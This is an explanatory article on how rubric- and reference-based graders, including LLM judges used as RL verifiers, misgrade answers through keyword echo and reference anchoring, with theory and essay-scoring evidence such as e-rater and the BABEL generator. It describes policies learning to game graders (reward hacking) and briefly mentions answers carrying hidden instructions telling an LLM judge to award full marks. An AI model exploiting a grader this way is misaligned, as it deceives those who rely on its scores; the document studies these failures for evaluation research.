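# Keyword matching and reference anchoring in graders that use rubrics or reference answers

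## How graders use rubrics and reference answers

The grader who scores an answer may be a teacher, a paid examiner, a program that compares strings of text, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted or trained to score answers. In holistic grading, the grader scores the answer's overall quality without a rubric or reference answer. In rubric-guided grading, the grader uses a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, often weighted. A rubric made up of yes-or-no items is called a checklist. In reference-guided grading, the grader compares the answer with a reference answer, also called the gold answer or answer key, which is assumed to be correct.

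Rubrics and references exist largely to make grading consistent across candidates. They also help LLM judges. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that six models all judged ordinary answers more accurately when given a reference answer. But both aids can also cause errors. An answer can earn credit by repeating the rubric's words or by meeting a criterion only in form, and a correct answer can lose marks because it looks different from the reference. Whether a grader without the aid would have done any better on the same answers matters as much as how common these errors are.

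### Examinations, benchmarks and training

The essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, is graded holistically. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, each essay gets a score on a six-point scale for its overall quality, and a computer program called e-rater contributes to that score. ETS explains that such programs often rely on features such as grammar, style and organization. ETS also publishes scoring guides that describe the levels, so holistic and rubric-guided grading overlap somewhat, but the GRE's grading is still holistic because the score isn't a sum of points for separate criteria.

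Science examiners add up points using a mark scheme, which is part rubric and part reference answer. It lists the creditable points and the wordings that earn each one. Under Cambridge International's *Biology 0610/61 Paper 6 Alternative to Practical May/June 2023 Mark Scheme* (2023), examiners must not give marks for keywords that a candidate uses incorrectly. They must also credit valid answers that go beyond the scheme, consulting a team leader where appropriate. The abbreviation "AW" means that alternative wording is acceptable, while an underlined word is one the candidate has to use, so a paraphrase of it does not meet the criterion.

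*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubrics used in language model benchmarks to educational measurement and sorts current benchmarks by how finely they divide quality. MT-Bench asks for one overall judgment, G-Eval scores several dimensions separately, and HealthBench breaks quality into yes-or-no items. HealthBench has 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Its LLM judge sees one criterion at a time and returns true or false. The judge's instructions, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reprints from the original code, tell it to answer true only if the response meets every part of the criterion. Multiple-choice benchmarks are the simplest case of reference-guided grading, since the reference answer is a letter.

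The third use is training. Reinforcement learning has a model (the policy) write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely; the grader whose verdict serves as the reward is the verifier. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer counts for as much as its reward $R_i$ stands above or below the group's:

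$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The reward can come from any of the three ways of grading. In mathematics it is often 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried all three on the same 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 16 answers per prompt. Two judges rated each answer from 1 to 10, one on overall impression and the other against a reference answer. Other judges used a rubric written for each prompt, and the models trained on those rubrics performed best.

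The setup used by Gunjal and colleagues also shows how much the categories overlap in practice. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating instead of tallying points. Language models that could see the reference answer drafted the rubrics, with 7 to 20 items per prompt, so any narrowness in the reference could pass into the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that checking an answer against a key is the same as using a rubric with one criterion.

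### The weighted rubric score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an answer as follows. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable. The grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. Then

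$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the answer satisfies and the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. It lies between 0 and 1.

Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2022) for a biology paper covers a question much like "Why does bread dough rise?" It offers two marks for an explanation that refers to any two of three points: that yeast respires or ferments, that this produces carbon dioxide, and that the bubbles become trapped in the dough. A more demanding rubric, made up for illustration, might have four criteria with a total weight of 15. The two answers below can be scored with it.

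Answer A: "Tiny living things in the dough eat the sugar and give off the same gas that makes soda fizzy. The stretchy stuff in the wet flour holds the gas in, so the dough puffs up."

Answer B: "Yeast, fermentation, carbon dioxide and gluten are all important in making bread dough rise."

One grader looks for words and the other reads for meaning.

| Criterion | Weight | A, by words | A, by meaning | B, by words | B, by meaning |
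|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names yeast or another gas-producing microbe | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says it turns sugar into carbon dioxide | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says gluten traps the gas | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Contains no false statement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

The grader that looks for words gives A 3/15 (0.2) and B full marks. The grader that reads for meaning gives A full marks and B 6/15 (0.4).

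The first three criteria are presence-based, meaning that they reward an answer for containing something, while the fourth is absence-based and requires the answer to be free of something. A rubric writer can phrase the fourth positively, as in the table, or write "contains a false statement" with a weight of −3, and the formula gives the same result. Absence-based criteria are common. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 28,962 of the criteria described content to show and 12,218 described content to avoid.

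An empty answer contains no false statement either, so it scores 3/15 under this formula. HealthBench's scoring avoids this. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a negative criterion subtracts points when the answer meets it and adds nothing otherwise, the divisor is the sum of the positive points only, and any total below zero becomes zero. With the false-statement criterion at −3, an empty bread answer gets 0/12, and B, graded on its meaning, gets 3/12.

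The choice between the two formulas matters much less for GRPO training than for reading a benchmark table. On any single prompt, one score is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, except when HealthBench's floor at zero applies, and the GRPO formula cancels both the scale and the shift.

Judges can also misgrade empty answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a clinical benchmark with HealthBench-style scoring, describes a check in which the judge received an empty answer and should have marked every criterion "not met". On 14 of 30 items, the judge instead treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing to answer. The problem went away after a rewording that required an explicit refusal in the text.

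### What goes wrong in the bread example

The word-matching grader makes two false positives on answer B, giving it 9 points it didn't earn, and three false negatives on answer A, withholding 12 points it earned.

Answer B earns those 9 points by keyword echo, the repetition of terms from a rubric or reference without the substance they stand for. It might fool a real examiner too, because it contains "fermentation" and "carbon dioxide", which would earn both of Pearson Edexcel's marks if the examiner only ticked off words. The scheme's only safeguard is its requirement that the answer be "an explanation". Cambridge's rule about keywords would not catch B, because B says almost nothing with the keywords and so uses none of them incorrectly. According to Pearson Edexcel's *Examiners' Report* (2022), weaker candidates on the dough question instead wrote vaguely about enzymes being active or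 said that the yeast produced oxygen.

B keeps 6 points under the careful grader, and both credits are correct by the rubric's wording because B names yeast and contains no false statement. But the first criterion was presumably meant to test whether the student knows what produces the gas, and B gives yeast no role. B avoids false statements by stating almost nothing. This is form-only satisfaction, in which an answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. A better grader would not help, because this one applied the rubric faithfully, so someone has to rewrite the criterion.

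Suppose the grader has a reference answer instead of a rubric: "Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gluten traps as bubbles." A grader that scores by resemblance will prefer B, which shares four key terms with the reference, to A, which shares almost none. This is reference anchoring, in which correct answers lose marks for differing from the reference. They can differ in content as well as wording. A student who bakes sourdough might correctly say that bacteria produce some of the gas. *Characterization of Lactic Acid Bacteria and Yeast from Grains as Starter Cultures* measured carbon dioxide from three strains of lactic acid bacteria, though the yeast produced more of it and faster. The rubric allows for this answer by including "another gas-producing microbe", while the reference mentions only yeast.

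Li and colleagues call the two effects of a reference "format bias", in which a judge prefers responses that share the reference's structure or key words, and "solution fixation bias", in which it penalizes valid solutions that differ from the reference. They also describe a "criteria loophole bias", in which a judge with a rubric overlooks whatever the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues count a verifier's verdict as false when it disagrees with the majority vote of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They use this panel only to check verdicts, not to train the policy. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, 10.3% of its verdicts on medical prompts were false positives and 6.8% were false negatives. On science prompts, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-5's rates were all below 5%. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive figures understate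 the share of unmet criteria that get credit. The paper notes that the panel's verdicts are not ground truth. The panel also applies the same rubric as the verifiers, so its verdicts cannot reveal faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues look for those faults with judges who see no rubric.

In training, the rubric score is a proxy reward, meaning that training optimizes the score rather than the quality it stands for. If a GRPO group contained only A and B, the word-matching verifier's rewards of 0.2 and 1.0 would be normalized to −1 for A and +1 for B, and the policy would learn to write like B. With the careful verifier, the signs would reverse. Real groups are larger, but the policy still learns from differences in the verifier's scores. An answer may also contain hidden instructions telling an LLM judge to award full marks, but that attack exploits the judge's tendency to follow instructions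 and is a separate problem.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical arguments can prove when a policy can exploit a grader's errors and when those errors are harmless. These arguments rest on assumptions about the grader and the policy, which researchers then have to check against real graders and policies.

Scores from live examinations come from real candidates with something at stake. If human readers and a scoring program disagree about the same essays, the disagreement shows where the program errs in practice, although it is often hard to tell which feature of an essay caused it. Researchers can also plant answers, such as a list of rubric terms or a weak essay stuffed with them. They then know exactly what changed and can see whether the grader gives undeserved credit, but they don't learn how many candidates would write such answers.

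Comparing rubric-guided or reference-guided grading with holistic grading requires grading the same answers with and without the aid. The error rate for rubric-guided grading can't show that rubrics make grading worse unless the rate for unaided grading is also known, because unaided graders have weaknesses too, such as a bias toward length and formatting. The cleanest test for reference anchoring is probably to keep the answer fixed and change the reference or the criterion. If the score then changes by more than the grader's ordinary variation, the change in the aid caused it.

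In an audit, auditors recheck answers that a grader marked wrong and count how many were correct. This measures false negatives in real use, though its accuracy depends on the auditors' judgment, and it misses false positives unless someone also samples the answers marked right.

Training runs test a grader harder than any of these, because the policy makes thousands of attempts and learns whatever scores well. A grading error that is rare on ordinary answers can therefore become common on the policy's answers. Detecting this requires a separate grader to score the policy's answers, and the findings apply primarily to the policy, grader and rubrics used in that run.

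## Theory: when a grader's errors can be exploited

### Quality, bias and noise

A grading error affects training only if it changes which answers come out ahead. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that an LLM judge gives to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$S(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + b(y) + \epsilon$$

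where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $b$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking, on their definition, happens when training raises the average of $b$ while average true quality stays flat or falls.

In the bread example, suppose the careful grader's scores equal the true quality. The word-matching grader has a bias of +0.6 on answer B, which lists the terms, and −0.8 on answer A, which explains the process in plain language. Keyword echo exploits a positive bias, and reference anchoring is a negative bias against correct answers that look unusual. If B's real quality is closer to zero than to the careful grader's score of 0.4, the careful grader is also biased, because of the rubric.

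Any score can be written as true quality plus some remainder, so the equation holds for every judge. It is useful because the part of the remainder that depends on the answer behaves very differently in training from the part that doesn't. Wang and colleagues also distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias from how fast it then exploits it, and they study this by planting known biases in a judge.

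### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer.

Take one yes-or-no criterion. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of undeserving answers that get credit, and let $\rho^-$ be the false-negative rate, the share of deserving answers that don't. If the errors are random, a deserving answer gets an average verdict of $1-\rho^-$ and an undeserving one gets $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

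$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+$$

With 10% false negatives and 30% false positives, deserving answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and undeserving ones 0.3. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. The 0.3 average for undeserving answers doesn't matter in itself, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the factor $J$ is exact for rewards centered in this way, but that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the result.

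That division can remove much of the signal. The grader in this example leaves 61% of the normalized signal when half of the policy's answers are correct, but only 38% when one in ten is correct. In the second case, a perfect grader's rewards would vary little, so GRPO would magnify the rare successes. Random false positives add variation and weaken that effect.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the consequences through training. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplest model

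$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

The right side has a minus sign and every factor other than $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. They die out if $J$ is positive, take over if it is negative, and stay equally common on average if it is zero. When $J$ is positive, the policy ends up where it would have with a perfect grader, but later. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$. The same rule gives about 1.7 times as many at $J = 0.6$, but their equation, which includes the standard deviation, gives a 2.7-fold slowdown while only one answer in ten is correct.

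False negatives also make the last mistakes slower to remove. The probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$ if the grader makes random false negatives and $1/t^2$ if it makes none. The model assumes that the policy sometimes finds a correct answer, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. It also leaves out the penalty that many training runs impose for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the policy settles short of full correctness at a level that depends on $J$, so more training would not make up the whole loss.

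### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation above assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of credit, but keyword echo violates that assumption. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to the dough question explain the process correctly in the rubric's terms, 30% merely list the terms, and 50% do neither. A word-matching grader credits all the explanations and all the lists. It has no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 30/80, or 37.5%, so $J$ is 0.625.

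That is slightly better than the grader with random errors, which would eventually teach the policy to answer correctly every time. But a list of terms now earns full credit on every attempt, as a correct explanation does, so taking more samples doesn't average the error away. As lists replace the other wrong answers, the false-positive rate climbs toward 100% and $J$ falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift during training, but then the starting value of $J$ is of little use in predicting how training ends.

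The policy can't trigger some systematic errors. For example, a grader might misjudge every question about fungi, but the policy doesn't choose its questions. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Keyword echo is a likely candidate, since language models can easily produce technical terms and often do so without encouragement.

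It also matters whether the trigger tends to accompany good answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect grader. In the dough example, 40% of answers with the rubric's terms are correct, compared with 20% overall, and the conditional advantage is +0.5. In their arithmetic experiments with planted errors, common triggers tended to stall progress when the conditional advantage was positive and to destroy the policy's ability when it was negative. Keyword echo probably has a positive conditional advantage in most subjects, because people who understand a topic usually use its vocabulary.

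### When accepted errors spread

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, the verifier, supplies the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give exact conditions for the spread of accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier rewards. They assume that the reward is 0 or 1, that the verifier and the questions stay fixed, and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. They model training as following the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, without sampling noise.

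Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then $p(1-q)$. Training maximizes $p$ and is indifferent to $q$. Reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the error share grows from 20% to 30%, correctness rises from 40% to 42%. If the error share instead grows to 40%, correctness falls to 36%.

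A second result concerns when $q$ grows. For correct answers $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected answers $N$, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, which are the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters to make each kind of answer more likely. The error share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The squared term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with $q$, so growth in accepted errors can lead to further growth. The dot product can have either sign. It is positive when adjustments that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. Learning fermentation vocabulary might have this effect if it helps the policy write lists even more than it helps the policy write explanations.

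Moya and colleagues give a small example with one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable parameter for each. The condition then depends only on whether $p_H$, the probability of the accepted error, is larger than $p_G$, the probability of the correct answer. Whichever is larger increases its lead. If the dough example starts with 20% correct answers, 30% lists and 50% other answers, their equations predict that correct answers rise to about 28%, then fall to about 17% by the time the verifier accepts 99% of answers. If the starting shares of correct answers and lists were swapped, lists would rise and then fall instead. Moya and colleagues present the example only as an illustration of the mechanism, and in a real language model the more common kind need not come to dominate, because different answers share parameters.

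### What the training record cannot reveal

The same paper proves that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it contains every question, answer, verdict and parameter update. Suppose all the accepted answers are correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Training then runs identically and leaves the same record, so any test that uses only the record will report errors equally often in both cases.

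Knowing that a grader has accepted some wrong answers isn't enough to identify them. Any method that labels accepted answers using only the record will, under some possible assignment of true labels, mislabel a given answer at least half the time. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because swapping the labels of the correct and incorrect accepted answers would leave the record unchanged. The paper considers only rewards of 0 and 1, but its argument about identical records also applies to weighted rubric scores.

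These proofs rule out only guarantees that hold for every possible set of correct labels. A biologist reading answer B could still see that it explains nothing, by using knowledge that isn't in the record. Moya and colleagues show that audits, which supply true labels for some accepted answers, can make a guarantee possible. Their correction reduces audited errors without changing the current growth rate of acceptance, so any drop in accepted errors is matched by an equal gain in correct answers. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover the errors the policy is producing and the correction is stronger than the pressure toward those errors.

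The assumption of no false negatives is a serious limitation for graders that use references, because they may reject correct answers with unusual wording, and training can then eliminate those answers. Suppose accepted correct answers rise from 20% to 35% of all answers and accepted errors fall from 20% to 10%, while rejected correct answers fall from 30% to 5%. The accepted answers are now more accurate, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 50% to 40%. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for audits fails in this situation unless there is a limit on how fast rejected correct answers disappear. The impossibility results still hold, as does the condition for the growth of errors among accepted answers.

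Systematic false negatives are generally less dangerous than false positives, because the policy can often learn to avoid them by adopting wording the grader accepts. Accuracy may then recover, though with less varied answers. But if the grader rejects every correct answer the policy can produce to a question, the policy learns nothing from that question.

Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is that it has no theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, but their results cover plain gradient ascent on the reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

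### Can a finite rubric capture quality?

The errors so far have come from graders misapplying sound criteria. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed list of criteria can be inadequate even with perfect grading. For any finite set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each assigning a number to every pair of question and answer, there is some true reward $R$, with positive variance, that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria. The best such sum predicts $R$ no better than a constant guess.

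The proof subtracts each criterion's average and treats the result as a vector in a space whose dimensions correspond to the different ways scores could vary across answers. The $n$ criteria span at most $n$ dimensions. If the space has more than $n$ dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and $R$ can be that direction.

The theorem's proof shows that for each fixed rubric there is at least one bad reward. It assigns no probabilities to rewards, so it doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' reading that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems explain ways fixed criteria can fail and don't refute how those criteria perform in complex real settings.

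The theorem gives some reason to doubt a single rubric for all tasks, because essays, proofs and medical advice call for different standards. It also applies to a rubric for one question if there are enough different answers, but the reward it produces there can be absurd. Suppose the criteria are "names the microbe" and "names the gas", and answers that meet both, neither, only the first, or only the second are equally common. Let true quality be 1 for answers that meet both criteria or neither, and 0 for the rest, though no biology teacher would grade that way. Average quality is then 0.5 whether or not an answer names the microbe, and likewise for the gas, so no weighting of the two criteria gives a score that correlates with quality.

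More importantly, the theorem's rubric is fixed first, and the reward is then chosen so that the rubric fails. Someone writing a rubric for one question starts with an idea of a good answer and chooses criteria to fit it. There may be an excellent rubric for a given standard of quality, and the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise. The theorem also covers only weighted sums. A judge who reads the criteria and then gives an overall rating, as in the most successful setup of Gunjal and colleagues, can account for combinations of criteria that a sum misses.

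Two limits do carry over to single questions. First, correlation depends on which answers are being graded. The criterion "names yeast" may separate good students from weak ones, but it can't distinguish between a policy's answers once they all name yeast. Second, yes-or-no criteria distinguish poorly among the best answers, a limit Chen and colleagues discuss apart from the theorem. Two explanations of rising dough can both score 15/15 even though one is much clearer, and if every answer in a GRPO group gets full marks, the policy learns nothing from that group.

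### What theory leaves to measurement

Published error rates may not be enough to apply even the simple formula for random errors. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, but these are shares of all verdicts. Calculating $J$ requires the false positive rate among unmet criteria and the false negative rate among met criteria. With these figures, $J$ would be about 0.66 if the answers met half of the criteria, but about 0.40 if they met 80%.

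Neither figure would show whether the errors were random or depended on particular words. Theory also can't establish how readily an LLM judge credits a bare list of terms, or how many correct answers a typical answer key leaves out. Finding out requires checking each grader's verdicts on actual answers.

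## Evidence from essay scoring in real examinations

### What e-rater measures

Examiners have used essay-scoring programs for decades. The best documented is e-rater, which ETS began using on live GRE essays in 2008. E-rater scores an essay by a weighted sum of measurable features, so strictly speaking it uses neither a rubric nor a reference answer. ETS sets the weights by regression on essays that human readers have graded holistically, choosing those that best predict the readers' scores.

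Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) describe eleven e-rater features in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a volume of ETS research. Nine concern the quality of the writing, including organization, development, vocabulary, and errors in grammar and usage. The other two compare the essay's words with those in high- and low-scoring essays on the same question, which is the closest e-rater comes to having a reference answer.

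A program can compute most of these features without interpreting the essay's meaning. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) explains that e-rater estimates development and organization from the number and average length of discourse elements (roughly, paragraphs), and vocabulary complexity from the length and rarity of the words. Good writers tend to do well on these measures, but a candidate can produce long paragraphs, varied sentences, rare words and the question's own terms without making an argument.

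The measures work well on ordinary essays. On the GRE task that asks candidates to take a position on an issue, one human reader's scores correlated at 0.74 with a second reader's and at 0.79 with those of an e-rater version that ignored content. Adding the two vocabulary comparisons raised the second figure only to 0.80. The researchers concluded that human readers had given content little weight. But the result would be the same if readers gave content a lot of weight and the candidates who argued well also wrote long, correct essays. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires essays that are strong in form and weak in content, or the reverse.

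### The 2001 challenge

Before ETS adopted e-rater for the GRE, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited writing experts to write essays that the program would score too high or too low. They told the experts how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. According to the researchers' summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, 27 people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They wrote 63 essays on four questions. Two trained readers then graded the essays holistically without knowing what each writer had intended.

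The writers made a prediction for 54 of the essays. The table compares e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' scores, on a six-point scale.

| Writer's aim | Essays | Gap in the predicted direction | Gap of 1 point or more | Gap of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| Score too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The half-point gaps don't mean much, since the two readers gave identical scores to only 52% of the essays. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, and in most of them e-rater gave the higher score. The experts found it much easier to get undeserved credit from e-rater than to make it undervalue good writing.

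Writers produced the widest gaps by repeating the same paragraphs several times, or by repeating one paragraph with a slightly reworded opening, a few substituted words and the sentences in a different order. Other writers came closer to keyword echo by including relevant content words and complex sentences in essays that used faulty logic, rambled or missed the point.

Agreement on ordinary essays did little to predict this. In a study of about 1,700 students by the same researchers, e-rater came within a point of human readers on 93% of essays, against 99% for two humans. On the challenge essays, the figures were 65% and 92%. The tricks may not explain all of the drop. E-rater at that time rarely gave very high or very low scores, so it would probably have overrated any essay bad enough to earn a 1. The experts also had a description of the program that an ordinary candidate would not have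 had. Still, this is a direct comparison between a feature-based grader and human holistic grading, because the readers graded the same essays, and they were much less impressed by them.

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not evaluate essays accurately if it were the only grader in a high-stakes test. ETS later added filters for repeated text and for essays with little connection to the question.

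### The BABEL generator

Defenders of automated scoring replied that experts might fool the programs but students could not. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman responded by trying to fool them with a program less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote the program, which takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. A typical sentence is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The team built it in four weeks, meeting once a week, and based the design largely on ETS's published account of e-rater.

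Education Week (2014) described a demonstration in which one of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile. Perelman also paid to use an ETS practice site where e-rater scored GRE-style essays. Of 38 BABEL essays scored there, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. High-scoring essays received automated praise for their clear positions and logically connected ideas.

Length seems to have strongly affected the scores. The site accepted up to 1,000 words, so Perelman lengthened many of the essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two BABEL texts on the same keywords. In Perelman's published list of scores and lengths, 14 of the 21 essays with at least 950 words got a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. The four essays that got a 4 were the four shortest. One essay of 1,071 words got a 0 for exceeding the limit.

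BABEL is therefore better evidence about the effect of length and rare words than about the effect of repeating the question's keywords. Every essay was built around those keywords, including the ones that scored lowest, and Perelman didn't test essays without them. The experiment shows that a commercial version of e-rater gave top marks to meaningless text, but not what the same text would have earned on a live GRE, where a human would also have read it.

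### Human readers and screening

That human reader was ETS's main safeguard. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a procedure in which one person scored each GRE essay and e-rater only checked that score. If the two scores matched, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the human scores, adding a third reader if the first two were more than a point apart. E-rater's score never entered the final mark, so a BABEL essay with a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from each reader would have received a final score of 1.

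By March 2020 the rule had changed. According to an ETS page that Perelman quotes, ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed, and called in a second reader only when they didn't. BABEL's nonsense essays would still have failed, but human review stops modest inflation much less reliably. If a candidate padded a decent essay so that a reader gave it a 4 and e-rater a 5, the padding would have added half a point, provided ETS counted a one-point gap as close agreement.

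ETS also uses "advisories" to flag unusual essays for human attention. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) tested the existing advisories on more than 100,000 BABEL essays covering five tasks from three high-stakes tests. None triggered an advisory, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version with added measures of grammaticality and coherence gave more 3s on some tasks, but the researchers, two of them ETS employees, judged that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

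They then trained a classifier to recognize BABEL text from the features e-rater already computed. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back for testing. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so rare that its values on e-rater's measure of sophistication didn't overlap with those of genuine essays. The classifier could therefore use the rare words to detect BABEL text, even though the scoring formula counted them as a strength.

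The more informative test used 434,656 essays from real candidates. The classifier flagged only 90 of them as resembling BABEL's text (the abstract's figure of 76 covers just one of the five tasks). Human readers had already given all 90 little or no credit. They marked 58 as unscorable or off topic, gave 31 a score of 1 and gave one a 2. One flagged essay appears to swap ordinary words for odd synonyms, such as "perusing" section for what was evidently a reading section.

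Perelman objects that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. He is concerned about students who memorize long words and inflate their prose. The detector was trained on pure nonsense, so its low count is weak evidence of how many students do that. Cahill and colleagues concede that the detector addresses only one strategy and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify. But they cite an ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged. Perelman replies that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

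### Signs of the problem among real candidates

Human readers and e-rater have graded large numbers of the same GRE essays in live scoring. Their average scores were nearly identical for most groups of candidates, but Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than the readers did. They found no such gap for Taiwan or for other Asian countries.

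One possible explanation, which Perelman quotes from ETS's researchers, is that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorize long passages. Memorized text is fluent and well organized, so it scores well on e-rater's features. A human reader may recognize it as partly off topic and mark it down. If so, candidates in real examinations were gaining machine credit for form without relevant substance. But another ETS analysis of score gaps between groups found that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too little and gave long essays too much credit, which could produce a gap without any memorizing. The averages can't separate these causes or show how many candidates used prepared text. Partly because of this gap, ETS's researchers recommended using e-rater only as a check on human scores.

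### Automated scoring in current examinations

ETS still uses e-rater to score GRE essays. In its current guidance for score users, ETS says that trained analysts review all the essays with similarity-detection software, and that experienced content experts review them too. Similarity detection is a sensible defense against memorized passages, but not against padding that students write themselves. The guidance doesn't specify whether a person also scores every essay, as the older procedures required.

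Some examinations rely on programs more heavily. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, cite PTE Academic, an English test, as a large operational test with fully automated scoring. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, named Ohio's public schools as users of automatic scoring without human intervention. They also repeat complaints about Utah's system, where students reportedly scored lower for using keywords from the question and higher for adding unrelated content. If those reports are right, repeating the question's keywords doesn't raise scores under every automated essay scorer. Australia planned to use programs to score the writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed this indefinitely after public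 criticism.

Estonia is considering LLM judges. It plans to move its year 9 basic school examination to computers in 2027 and the upper secondary one later. Karjus and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,545 essays from a 2024 trial examination, which some students clearly didn't take seriously. Unlike e-rater, the models used an official rubric, which has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each. The researchers gave each model one criterion at a time, and it produced an explanation and a score.

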